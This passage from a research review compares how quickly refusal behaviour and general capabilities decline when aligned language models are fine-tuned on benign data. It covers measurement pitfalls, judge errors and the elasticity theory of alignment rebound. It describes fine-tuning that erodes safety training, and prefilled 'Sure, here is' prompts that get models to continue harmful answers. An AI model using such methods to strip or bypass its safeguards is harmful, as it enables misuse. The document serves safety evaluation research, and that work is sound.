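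Both models lost most of their arithmetic ability. On GSM8K, Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 26.1% to 3.5% and Llama-2-13B-Chat from 43.1% to 2.1% (the paper's abstract gives the larger model's starting score as 28.8%). The smaller model's MMLU score fell only from 46.6% to 46.4%, while the larger model's fell from 54.6% to 41.9%. Both models got better at answering questions in several languages, probably because some of the training tasks were in Chinese and German.

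To measure instruction-following, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers from the original and the trained model. GPT-4 rated the original better in 58% of cases, the trained model better in 12%, and the rest as ties. The researchers measured safety the same way, using 178 instructions that ask for hateful text. Most of those comparisons were ties, and the researchers concluded that the training had left safety largely unaffected.

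That conclusion is too strong for the evidence, because four fifths of the comparisons could still have been ties if a fifth of a model's refusals had turned into hateful answers. Qi, Panda and colleagues later measured a loss of about that size in Llama-2-7B-Chat after it trained on chat summaries at twice the learning rate. TRACE rules out a collapse of refusal on this one kind of request, but not a moderate decline.

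The collapse in arithmetic probably overstates how much the models forgot. The training answers in the two arithmetic tasks are numbers with no working, and a model that learns to answer this way will do badly on problems that take several steps. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 add written reasoning to the training answers, the 7-billion-weight model's GSM8K score ended 12.7 points higher than with plain sequential training.

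Researchers still use the eight-task sequence, for example in *SAE-FD* (2026). *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025) applied several newer training methods to Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that general abilities often still declined. But losses this large may be less common outside such experiments. Harmon and colleagues found far less forgetting in widely used training pipelines than research on task sequences had suggested.

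#### Python exercises

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) provide a newer counterexample with actual refusal rates in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*. They used LoRA to train two aligned models on 374 short Python exercises with human-written solutions. Scores on tests of arithmetic, competition mathematics, science questions and database queries fell by an average of 38% in Gemma 2 2B and 35% in Llama 3 8B.

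Training barely changed how often the models refused AdvBench requests. Gemma refused 98.5% before training and 98.8% after. Llama started at 97.7%, and Wu and colleagues report that training had very little effect on its refusals. Instruction-following changed more. At the higher of two learning rates, Llama's IFEval score fell from 73.7% to 68.8%, while Gemma's rose from 57.6% to 60.2%.

Training on human-written solutions made both models worse even at Python exercises, by 22% for Gemma and 2% for Llama. When Llama trained on its own correct solutions instead, its average on the four other tests rose by 3%. The unfamiliar style of the human-written solutions, rather than the exercises themselves, therefore probably disrupted how the models answered.

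This result does not fit the first-tokens explanation well. Python solutions leave out a model's stock openings just as SQL queries do, yet training on SQL queries did weaken refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Wu and colleagues used newer models, LoRA and a set of openly harmful requests, any of which could explain the difference. They suggest that learning to code may not affect how a model responds to unsafe requests.

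### Safety losses without an old skill to compare

The only capability Alssum and colleagues tested was the skill each model had just learned, so their experiments can't show whether safety declines faster than older capabilities. Their results for plain fine-tuning do show how much the safety loss depends on the data when nearly everything else stays fixed.

The group started from the base version of Llama 2 7B and did the safety training itself, using 10,000 examples. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that only look dangerous. They then used LoRA to fine-tune the safe model for three passes over one of three benign datasets. They averaged the attack success rate over three sets of harmful requests, including AdvBench.

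| Benign training data | Gradient steps | Attack success after training | Score on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, arithmetic | 3,000 | 66.0% | 24.8% |
| SST2, sentiment of film reviews | 3,000 | 6.2% | 95.4% |
| NemotronCode, Python with explanations | 6,000 | 46.4% | 20.7% |

The arithmetic and sentiment runs used the same number of steps, batch size and learning rate, but the arithmetic run left the model with more than ten times the attack success rate. Alssum and colleagues don't explain the difference. The short answers in the sentiment data can't be the whole reason, because short-answer examples were among the most damaging when Bach and colleagues sorted the Dolly dataset. Replacing a tenth of the sentiment data with harmful examples raised the attack success rate to 78.3%, so the model could also become unsafe in that run.

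The arithmetic result is also far above the 3.3% that Qi, Panda and colleagues got after three passes over GSM8K. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has the same architecture, but Meta had trained it for safety with much more elaborate methods than imitating 10,000 examples. The studies also used different test requests and judges, but a gap of more than 60 points suggests that safety trained in a research setting may be far easier to lose than the safety of a released model.

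### One reasoning model, tested by two groups

Separate studies measured the safety and capabilities of the reasoning model s1.1-7B. After training on worked solutions, the model gave 54% fewer safe responses in Xie and colleagues' tests, while Harmon and colleagues found a small net gain on multiple-choice questions.

The two groups didn't coordinate their tests, so this is weaker evidence than a single study would give. But the contrast is large, and a developer who relied on the multiple-choice questions would have seen no sign of a problem.

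### The results side by side

The table gives relative losses. "Full" means full fine-tuning, and "no old skill" means the researchers tested only the newly trained task. For Alssum and colleagues, the safety losses are upper limits, because the loss was smaller than the final attack success rate if some attacks had already succeeded before the benign training.

| Study | Model | New data | Method | Safety loss | Capability loss | Larger loss |
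|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thede and colleagues | Llama 3.1 and 3.3 (8B, 70B) | legal and general | DPO | 7.1% | 1.2% (reasoning) | depends on the skill |
| Thede and colleagues | Qwen 3 (4B to 80B) | legal and general | DPO | 1.1% | 5.3% (tool use) | depends on the skill |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 Alpaca examples | full | 74% | 20% (MMLU) | safety |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 Alpaca examples | full | 69% | 59% (MMLU), or 93% above chance | depends on the correction |
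| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 Alpaca examples | LoRA | 41% | 5% (MMLU) | safety |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 100 Alpaca examples | full | 61% | 6% (MMLU) | safety |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 5,000 Alpaca examples | full | 55% | 32% (MMLU) | safety |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 5,000 Alpaca examples | LoRA | 2.0% | 3.5% (MMLU) | capability, slightly |
| Xie and colleagues; Harmon and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B (s1.1-7B) | worked solutions | instruction fine-tuning | 54% | net gain | safety |
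| Wu and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Python exercises | LoRA | none | 38% (four tests) | capability |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Python exercises | LoRA | very little | 35% (four tests) | capability |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | eight tasks in a row | full | mostly ties | 87% (GSM8K), under 1% (MMLU) | capability, in arithmetic |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-2-13B-Chat | eight tasks in a row | full | mostly ties | 95% (GSM8K), 23% (MMLU) | capability |
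| Alssum and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | arithmetic | LoRA | at most 66% | no old skill | no comparison |
| Alssum and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | sentiment | LoRA | at most 6% | no old skill | no comparison |
| Alssum and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | code | LoRA | at most 46% | no old skill | no comparison |

Safety fell further in five rows and capability in five. In the other three, which fell further depends on the skill or the correction for guessing. The five-to-five tie means little because the rows aren't independent. Of the five rows in which safety fell further, four come from Guo and colleagues, and all five started from either Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B.

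When safety scores fell further than capability scores, they usually fell by half or more, while knowledge scores fell by a fifth or less. When capability clearly fell further, the large losses were in skills that require the model to reason in writing, and the new training data consisted largely of short, specialized answers. Alpaca and the worked solutions, by contrast, train a model to respond at length to whatever it is asked. That might be why refusal weakens, though Alssum and colleagues' arithmetic run weakened it as much with narrow data. The training data may not be the reason at all, because the studies in which refusal held used different harmful requests from those in which it collapsed.

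Most of the table is weak evidence about speed. Thede, Wu, Alssum and their colleagues, and the two studies of s1.1-7B, report safety only before and after each run, or only after. Wang and colleagues tracked reasoning after every task in the sequence but reported safety only for the finished models. When two losses come from the same run, the larger one was faster on average over that run. But the average depends on when training stops, and Llama's long run shows that which loss is larger can change.

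Only Guo and colleagues' results show anything about timing. Under full fine-tuning, both of their models had lost more than half of their safe responses by step 25. Llama lost half of its above-chance knowledge between steps 25 and 1,250, and Qwen had not lost half by step 1,250. In those two models, at that learning rate, safety had a shorter half-life than knowledge, but without checkpoints between steps 25 and 1,250, the results can't establish how much shorter.

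## How the choice of test changes the comparison

After Guo and colleagues' long training run, Llama-3.1-8B gave 69% fewer safe responses. Its MMLU score fell by 59%, or by 93% if the points a model could earn by guessing are subtracted first. Safety appears to decay more than knowledge under the first calculation and less under the second, though both use the same answers. Several other testing choices matter just as much.

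### Subtracting the points from guessing

The usual formula for relative forgetting, which Luo and colleagues applied mostly to multiple-choice tests, divides the loss by the whole original score. Chance-corrected forgetting divides it by only the part of that score above random guessing:

chance-corrected forgetting = (score before − score after) / (score before − chance)

Chance is 25% on a four-option test and 50% on a yes-or-no test. Harmon and colleagues derive the correction from a simple picture of test-taking, in which the model either knows an answer or picks at random among k options. If its accuracy is a, then

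known share = (k × a − 1) / (k − 1)

After correcting for guessing, a model that scores 60% on a four-option test knows about 47% of the answers, so it can't forget more than that. The known share is sometimes very small. In *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026), only about a third of the starting model's MMLU accuracy came from knowledge rather than guessing.

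Real models don't guess evenly among the options. A model that can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time, and one that has stopped answering in the expected format can score below chance. The correction for guessing is therefore an estimate, and it is unreliable when the original score is close to chance.

Correcting for random guessing makes a large difference to the order-swap experiment by Ung and colleagues, in which safety tasks lost more points than capability tasks in all nine pairs. Three of those pairs include CommonsenseQA 2, a set of yes-or-no questions. In two of the three, the safety task also has fixed options, so both scores can be corrected. These two safety tasks are ToxiGen, where the model labels statements about demographic groups as toxic or not, and BBQ, a three-option test of social bias.

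| Pair | Task learned first | Before | After | Relative forgetting | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen and CommonsenseQA 2 | ToxiGen (safety) | 91.2% | 53.1% | 41.7% | 92% |
| ToxiGen and CommonsenseQA 2 | CommonsenseQA 2 (capability) | 61.1% | 51.8% | 15.2% | 84% |
| BBQ and CommonsenseQA 2 | BBQ (safety) | 98.0% | 84.5% | 14% | 21% |
| BBQ and CommonsenseQA 2 | CommonsenseQA 2 (capability) | 61.1% | 53.7% | 12% | 67% |

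In the first pair, the safety loss is nearly three times the capability loss before the correction and only slightly larger after it. In the second pair, the capability loss becomes the larger of the two after the correction. The safety loss is still larger in the other seven pairs, so the correction reduces the number of pairs with a larger safety loss from nine to eight.

The corrected capability losses are imprecise because the model started only 11 points above guessing on CommonsenseQA 2. A two-point error in its final score in the first pair would change the loss from 84% to 66% or 102%. These two pairs are better evidence that the model never learned CommonsenseQA 2 well than that it forgot the task quickly.

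#### Refusal has a floor too

Even a model without safety training will give some safe responses, so scores on a refusal test have a floor above zero, although there are no options to guess from. In Qi, Panda and colleagues' results, this floor is 31.4% for the base version of Llama 2. After training on chat summaries, the aligned version loses 24% of its score by relative forgetting, but 36% of the part above the floor.

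Correcting only the capability score therefore biases the comparison toward finding that capabilities are more fragile. For example, if Llama 3.1 had the same safety floor as Llama 2, the model in Guo and colleagues' long Llama run would have lost all of its safety above that floor, compared with 93% of its knowledge above chance, and the apparent reversal would disappear. This is only a rough check, because the floor comes from a different model and a different judge.

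### Checking whether the answers are the same

Agreement with the original model is the share of test items on which the fine-tuned model gives the same answer as before fine-tuning. Kalajdzievski measured it on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of science questions, after training Llama 2 7B Chat on OpenOrca, the instruction dataset used to derive the power law for prediction drift. (The paper mistakenly expands ARC as "Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus", an unrelated set of visual puzzles.) Kalajdzievski also read the model's responses to 50 AdvBench requests.

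| After training on OpenOrca | ARC | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Score before | 54.1% | 32 of 50 |
| Score after | 52.0% | 16 of 50 |
| Relative forgetting | 3.9% | 50% |
| Chance-corrected forgetting | 7.2% | floor unknown |
| Agreement with the original model | 67.2% | 68% |

Refusal declined about 13 times as much as ARC when measured by relative forgetting, but the two changed equally when measured by agreement. Agreement on refusal was 68%, counting each response as either a refusal or an answer. Of the 50 requests, both the original and the fine-tuned model refused 16 and answered 18. The original refused the other 16, and the fine-tuned model answered them.

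Agreement counts every changed answer equally, whatever its direction. The changes in refusal all went in the same direction, but on ARC some answers went from right to wrong, some from wrong to right, and some from one wrong option to another. These changes affected 32.8% of the ARC questions in total, and right-to-wrong changes exceeded wrong-to-right changes by 2.1 percentage points. So at most 17.5% of the questions went from right to wrong, which is 32% of those the original model got right. The comparable figure for refusal is the share of the original model's refusals that were lost, which is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 66%. Refusal probably did decline more than ARC performance, but perhaps by much less than a factor of 13.

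The ARC and refusal numbers may not come from the same checkpoint. The ARC scores are from step 200 of a run whose LoRA rank Kalajdzievski doesn't state, while the refusal numbers are from the rank-8 model after training.

The original model's 32 refusals out of 50 are also surprisingly few, since the same model had an attack success rate of zero on AdvBench in tests by He and colleagues. The model probably refused less often in Kalajdzievski's test because the published example prompts already contain the start of a compliant reply, such as "Sure, here is". This skips the first few tokens, where Qi, Panda and colleagues found that safety training has most of its effect. The test therefore measured whether the model would back out of a harmful answer, which is harder than refusing at the outset.

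Training on news articles reduced refusals by only 25%, from 32 to 24, but reduced ARC accuracy much more than training on OpenOrca did. Kalajdzievski suggests that OpenOrca teaches a model to follow instructions, including harmful ones, while the news articles only teach it news.

### Easy and hard harmful requests

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on OpenOrca. They tested it on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and DirectHarm4. They wrote the 400 requests in DirectHarm4, which fall into four categories where fine-tuned models often fail. They also varied the template, the fixed text around each request. The plain template adds almost nothing, the Alpaca template adds a short generic instruction, and the third adds Meta's safety prompt, which tells the model to be helpful but safe.

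These are scores before and after one training run with the plain template:

| Template used in testing | ARC-Challenge accuracy | AdvBench attack success | DirectHarm4 attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 36.8% → 47.3% | 0.2% → 2.1% | 2.8% → 36.3% |
| Alpaca | 40.2% → 45.6% | 0.0% → 2.5% | 4.8% → 42.5% |
| Safety prompt | 20.1% → 46.8% | 0.0% → 0.2% | 0.8% → 2.5% |

With the plain template, the model lost about 2% of its safe responses on AdvBench and 34% on DirectHarm4. A researcher who used only AdvBench might conclude that the training had barely affected safety. Adding the safety prompt at test time cut the rate of unsafe responses on DirectHarm4 from 36.3% to 2.5%, while the ARC knowledge score barely changed. So the refusal score depends far more on the wording around the question than the knowledge score does, at least after this training.

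Before training, by contrast, the safety prompt reduced the model's ARC score from 36.8% to 20.1%. That is below chance, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. The same model scored 54.1% in Kalajdzievski's test. Training on OpenOrca then lowered the score by two points in Kalajdzievski's study but raised it by more than ten in the study by Lyu and colleagues. The training runs differed, but a likely reason is that Lyu and colleagues' prompts drew out less of what the original model knew, which left room for training to improve the format of its answers.

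#### Ceilings

AdvBench is a poor test of small losses of safety because aligned models refuse almost all of it. Suppose further training weakens a model's tendency to refuse by the same amount on every request. The model will immediately start answering requests it barely refused before, but it will keep refusing those it refused by a wide margin until that margin is gone. A test made up mostly of these requests will therefore show no change for a while and then a sudden fall. This could partly explain the flat-then-steep curves some groups report. On knowledge tests, models usually start with scores in the middle of the scale, where even a small change flips some answers, so a ceiling on the refusal test makes safety look sturdier by comparison.

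One way to allow for a ceiling is to compare odds, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of failed ones. On AdvBench, Lyu and colleagues' model went from one success in 520 requests to 11, so the odds rose about elevenfold. On DirectHarm4, they rose about twentyfold. The two results differ much less on this scale, but the AdvBench figure is very uncertain because it starts from a single success.

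Testing with harder requests introduces a different bias. Lyu and colleagues chose the DirectHarm4 categories because fine-tuned models did badly on them, so results on it are closer to a worst case than to an average.

Even two broad test sets can show opposite changes in the same model's safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), after Llama-3.1-8B was trained on GSM8K, its harmfulness rate fell well below the original level on SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of risk, but rose on 500 plainly harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset.

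### Options to choose from, or text to write

Most knowledge tests supply the possible answers, while refusal tests require the model to write its own. This difference alone could make refusal look more fragile than knowledge, since Joshi and colleagues found much larger declines on free-form tests than on fixed-choice ones.

The nine pairs are a partial exception. Only one of the three safety tasks, SaFeRDialogues, has written answers, and its scores fell the least, by 0.8 to 4.4 points. Ung and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a toxicity classifier scores the answers. Such a classifier could pass a bland or irrelevant reply as safe, even if the model no longer responded well to criticism of an unsafe remark.

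Vishnubhotla and colleagues show that a change in answer format can look like a loss of safety. They trained four models on several tasks, including ARC, where every answer is a single letter. Afterwards, the two Qwen models often answered harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard 3, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, marked many of these replies unsafe. Qwen3-8B's harmfulness rate rose from 6.8% to 35.8%, while its ARC accuracy rose from 86.4% to 91.0%.

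The model had become worse at writing replies, and the classifier counted that as harm, though a single-letter reply gives no help with a crime. Those numbers therefore appear to show the model losing nearly a third of its safe responses while improving at science. The same training raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate only from 5.1% to 6.5%.

The researchers recommend checking the perplexity of the replies, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model. High perplexity is a warning that the safety scores may be meaningless. They also suggest rewriting harmful requests as multiple-choice questions when the new training uses that format. This would make the safety test more like the knowledge test and show whether the model now picks harmful options.

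### Who decides what counts as a refusal

The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases, and an attack counts as a success if the response doesn't begin with one, such as "I cannot". Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls this a weak proxy because a response can avoid the listed phrases and still give no useful help. Further training makes the problem worse, since a model that learns a new style may also refuse in new words. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) also describes the opposite mistake, in which a response counts as a refusal because it opens with a safety warning, even though the model then complies.

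Model judges do better, but they disagree. Mu compared six of them on 400 responses that people had labeled. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of successful attacks a judge finds with the share of its findings that are right, ranged from 81.2% to 92.5%. On a harder set of 330 responses with no outright refusals, the popular JailbreakBench judge was right 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the attacks it counted as successful had failed according to the human labels.

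Researchers also apply different cutoffs to the same kind of score and call each result an attack success rate. Lyu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate harm from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a successful attack. *DataShield* (2026) counts a 4 as well, on the grounds that a 4 is already an explicit safety violation.

#### When a judge's errors matter most

A judge can be inaccurate and still measure change fairly well. Let p be the true share of harmful answers, s the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Then

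measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If s is 90% and f is 6% both before and after training, the measured change is 84% of the true change, so the judge's errors make a loss look smaller but can't make one appear where there is none. This is one advantage of reporting changes relative to the original model, as Thede and colleagues do in CapTrack.

The calculation fails if s or f changes during training. There is good reason to expect this, because further training nearly always changes a model's style, and style can affect a judge's error rates. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of the answers could raise a judge's rate of missed harmful answers by as much as 24 percentage points. If half of a model's answers are harmful, a shift that large lowers the measured rate of harmful answers by 12 points, even though the true rate is unchanged.

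A judge's accuracy on one set of answers is weak evidence about its accuracy on another. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a judge based on Llama-3.3-70B classified 98.3% of 120 sample responses correctly. But its agreement with people was only 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, when it judged a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B's answers to harmless requests that look dangerous. WildGuard, a widely used classifier, scored 0.60, and a judge with instructions written for this kind of request scored 0.81.

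### Willing but less able

A harmful answer requires both willingness to respond and the ability to give useful information, so even a perfect judge of harm would not be measuring refusal alone. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) separates these two requirements and finds that prompts that get around a model's safety training also tend to make its answers less capable.

Further training can also lower a model's harmfulness score while making it refuse less often, if the score multiplies the share of harmful requests answered by the average usefulness of the answers. For example, a model might answer 60% of harmful requests, with an average usefulness of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If more training raises the share answered to 80% but lowers the average usefulness to 0.4, the score falls from 0.48 to 0.32, even though the model refuses half as often.

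Something like this seems to have happened to Llama-3.2-1B. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained it on Alpaca for five epochs, its harmfulness rate, as measured by Llama Guard, often fell from the first epoch to the fifth, while its compliance with requests, as measured by a separate judge, rose. They suspect that incoherent answers from small models make the judges less reliable, which would be a different problem from a real loss of ability. A falling harmfulness score alone doesn't show that refusals have recovered.

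When a long training run also reduces the model's knowledge, a harmfulness score can make safety appear to hold steady or improve while capability scores get worse. A plain refusal rate avoids that problem, but it counts a clumsy insult and working instructions for a crime as equal failures.

### How much scores vary by accident

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a safety score changes when only minor details of the setup change. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 examples from either Dolly or Alpaca. They trained for five epochs and repeated each run with five random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. In total, they tested 150 checkpoints on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench.

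The largest gap between seeds was in the Llama model after four epochs on Dolly. It fulfilled 73% of the harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another, although the data, settings and number of steps were the same. A team that trained only once could have reported either number.

Repeated tests of the same model also gave different scores, because models usually pick each token partly at random, with the amount of randomness controlled by a setting called temperature. Scores generally varied more between runs for the fine-tuned models than for the originals, so a number of runs that gives a reliable score before fine-tuning may be too few afterwards. One model rebuked the user for requesting abuse of Asian students in one test and wrote the abuse in another.

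Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the Llama models' average harmfulness, but the ranges for different seeds overlapped so much that a single run could have shown the reverse. The higher temperature had no clear effect on Mistral.

This variation was too small to explain the loss of safety. Fine-tuning substantially increased harmfulness in every combination of these two models and two datasets. The variation is a bigger problem for comparisons that depend on a difference of a few points, such as whether refusal fell slightly more than reasoning or whether safety recovered a little between two epochs.

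As a control, Fraser and colleagues also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, which keeps the training procedure but removes most of the new content. Harmfulness ended only slightly above its original level, far below the level after ordinary training. Most of the increase in harmfulness after ordinary training therefore came from the unfamiliar answers rather than the training procedure.

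When the group fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, its harmfulness score instead fell below the original level. OpenAI's log showed that the company had checked the finished model against its usage policies before making it available. The group suspects that OpenAI added safety measures during training or when the model is used. If so, the score measures the whole service and can't show how fast the model itself loses its refusals.

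### What a fair comparison would measure

To compare the two rates fairly, researchers would need these measurements from the same training runs:

- **Both skills at the same checkpoints.** Several should fall within the first ten steps, when refusal sometimes drops fastest, and the rest should continue until the capability scores have clearly changed.
- **Refusal on requests of varying difficulty.** At least one set should start well below the ceiling, with the original model refusing perhaps 80%. Researchers should choose it before they see how the fine-tuned model does.
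- **Capabilities in both formats.** A multiple-choice score shows whether the knowledge is still there, and written answers test it under the same conditions as refusal.
- **A floor for each score.** For multiple choice this is the guessing rate. For refusal it is the score of a similar model without safety training, on the same requests and with the same judge.
- **Changes in each direction.** Counting refusals lost and gained, and right answers lost and gained, gives more information than either a net score or agreement. The original model should also take each test twice, to show how many answers change by chance.
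- **Willingness and harm as separate scores.** People should check a sample of the judge's verdicts on the fine-tuned model's own responses, because a check on the original model's responses may not carry over.
- **Repeated training runs.** Five seeds would show whether a gap of a few points is real.

A test with few requests also makes the comparison less precise. Kalajdzievski's 50% loss is based on 32 initial refusals, so the true loss could plausibly have been anything from 34% to 66%. With 320 initial refusals, the range would narrow to about 45% to 55%.

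This is a lot of testing, but it is feasible. Testing eight checkpoints from each of five runs three times on 400 harmful requests and 400 capability questions would produce 96,000 answers. Fraser and colleagues collected about 190,000 answers to harmful requests alone.

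## Two theories of why the rates differ

No experiment has yet measured refusal and capabilities together from the first gradient step, so explanations of the different rates still rely partly on theory. The elasticity theory derives the ratio between the two rates from the sizes of the training datasets. The curvature theory describes how the loss of any skill, including refusal, can build up over time, but it doesn't predict that safety decays faster than capabilities.

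### Elasticity

#### One compressor for several datasets

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A compressor can store each token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token. This is the token's training loss in different units, so lowering the loss shrinks the compressed file.

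Suppose one model has to compress three datasets: a huge one for pretraining (D₁), a small one for alignment (D₂) and a still smaller one for further fine-tuning (D₃). The model can't fit everything perfectly because its capacity is limited. It does best overall by fitting the mixture, which is nearly all D₁.

The theorem uses two ratios. The first, k, is the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂, and it is very large. The second, l, is the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂, and it is much less than one. Ji and colleagues conclude that as l grows,

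speed at which the fit to D₂ worsens ≈ C × k × speed at which the fit to D₁ worsens

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on k. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the softer spring stretches further. A dataset's size corresponds to the stiffness of its spring.

For example, suppose a model is trained on a trillion tokens of pretraining data and 100 million tokens of alignment data, so that k is 10,000, and suppose C is 1. If fine-tuning raises the average loss on pretraining text by 0.00002, it raises the average loss on alignment data by 0.2. The typical probability that the model gives to a token then falls by 0.002% for pretraining text and by 18% for alignment data.

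Only dataset size matters in this theory, so instruction-following, which also comes from a small dataset late in training, should be as vulnerable as refusal. That fits the run by Joshi and colleagues in which instruction-following fell far more than knowledge. The theory doesn't fit the nine pairs of Ung and colleagues. They gave every task the same number of examples, so k was near 1 and safety and capability tasks should have decayed about equally, but they didn't.

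The paper has been influential, and the 2025 version by Ji and colleagues won a Best Paper award at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference. But the proof has gaps that affect how far we can rely on the factor of k.

#### What the proof supports

The most serious problem is that the signs in the theorem contradict the paper's interpretation. Ji and colleagues measure the fit to each dataset as a constant minus the compression rate. A lower compression rate means a smaller file, so a rise in this measure means a better fit. In the theorem, the measure rises for both datasets, but the paper interprets the rise as damage. The calculation for the pretraining data also omits a term as large as the answer.

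Restoring that term gives a different relationship:

k × (change in loss on D₁) + (change in loss on D₂) ≈ 0

A model trained as well as its capacity allows on D₁ and D₂ together has minimized their combined loss. Near a minimum, a small change in the model leaves the combined loss almost unchanged, so if the loss on one dataset rises, the loss on the other has to fall. The alignment loss still changes k times as much as the pretraining loss, but in the opposite direction.

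The factor of k therefore still holds, but the claim that both fits get worse is wrong. Which fit gets worse depends on the new data. If D₃ resembles raw web text more than it resembles refusals, the alignment fit should get worse and the pretraining fit should improve very slightly. If the three datasets are unrelated, as the proof assumes, the alignment fit improves a little, because unrelated data flatten the mixture and leave more probability for responses that are rare in pretraining text.

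Ji and colleagues name a different assumption as their main theoretical limitation. They assume that response frequencies follow a Pareto distribution with the same parameters for every dataset. In a Pareto distribution, a few responses are very common and most are rare.

#### Joint and sequential training

The theorem also assumes that the model trains on all three datasets at once. Developers train on them one after another, which is a different problem.

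In joint training, a small D₃ has almost no effect. If D₃ is 1% of the size of the alignment data and k is 10,000, the proof's formula implies that the loss on the alignment data changes by less than a millionth, which no refusal test could detect. In sequential training, nothing preserves the old predictions, so a few hundred examples can cause catastrophic forgetting. A theorem about joint training therefore can't show that pretraining on trillions of tokens has more lasting effects than a short alignment stage, though that may well be true.

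The factor of 10,000 also can't hold for increases in loss of the size researchers measure. Bethune and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised the loss on pretraining data by about 0.05 through the learning rate alone. Ten thousand times that would be a rise of about 500 in the alignment loss, and a rise of even 7 would make each token of a refusal about a thousand times less likely.

#### The rebound experiments

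Ji and colleagues support the theory with two sets of experiments. In one, they tested whether undoing training is easier than continuing it. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on each of three datasets, saving three checkpoints per run. Then they trained later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones. Going backward gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. But the two directions use different text, so the loss could be lower simply because the earlier checkpoints' answers are more predictable, without any tendency to revert toward pretraining.

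The other set is more directly relevant to speed. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers to requests from the BeaverTails dataset, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. A separate model scored the safety of the results. They did the same with positive and then negative film reviews.

Safety fell quickly over the first few unsafe examples and then more slowly. The models with the most safe training started out safest, but their safety fell fastest and ended up lower than that of models with less safe training. Ji and colleagues call the fast decline "rebound", because the model starts far from its pretrained behavior, and the slow decline "resistance", because by then the model is close to it.

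Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly afterward. TinyLlama checkpoints from later in pretraining showed the same pattern. This supports the idea that more pretraining makes later training easier to undo.

These results don't measure the ratio in the theorem. Training on unsafe answers works directly against the training on safe ones, so a fast fall is unsurprising, and a score that starts high and has a floor will usually flatten out. This doesn't as easily explain why more safe training led to a worse final score. The experiments didn't test knowledge or reasoning, so they can't show whether capabilities fell more slowly, and the relative rate comes entirely from the derivation.

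The effect also appears outside safety training. Ji and colleagues trained models on negative reviews first and positive ones second, and those models rebounded too.

#### Later tests

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, repeated the rebound experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They gave the base models light instruction training, then used 8,192 examples in each stage. Safety rose during training on safe answers and quickly returned to its starting level during training on unsafe ones, no matter how long the safe stage had lasted.

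Misalignment was just as easy to undo. After training on deliberately bad advice, the models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, but a few training steps on good advice removed most of this behavior. That result is hard to explain if safety is uniquely fragile, but it is consistent with elasticity, under which pretraining should outweigh any small dataset.

Huang and colleagues also found that models keep traces of safety training after their behavior has reverted. They picked checkpoints at which the safety score had fallen back to its original level and measured how probable the old safe answers still were. In one run with Gemma-2-2B, the typical probability per token was 25% before any safety training. At the chosen checkpoints, it was 32% after a short safe stage and 35% after a long one. Models with longer safe stages also relearned safety faster. Huang and colleagues regard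 this as compatible with elasticity, but a pull toward pretraining can't by itself explain why the traces remain.

Their own theory divides each change in safety into a "driving force" from the new data and a "rebound force" from the model's existing predictions. In the simplest version, with a single token and no interaction between prompts, each training example raises the score of the target token and lowers the scores of all tokens in proportion to their current probability. If the model puts 90% of its probability on one refusal opening, that opening's score drops by 0.9 units, but if it spreads the same 90% evenly over ten openings, each score drops by only 0.09. Uniform refusals should therefore be easier to train away than varied ones.

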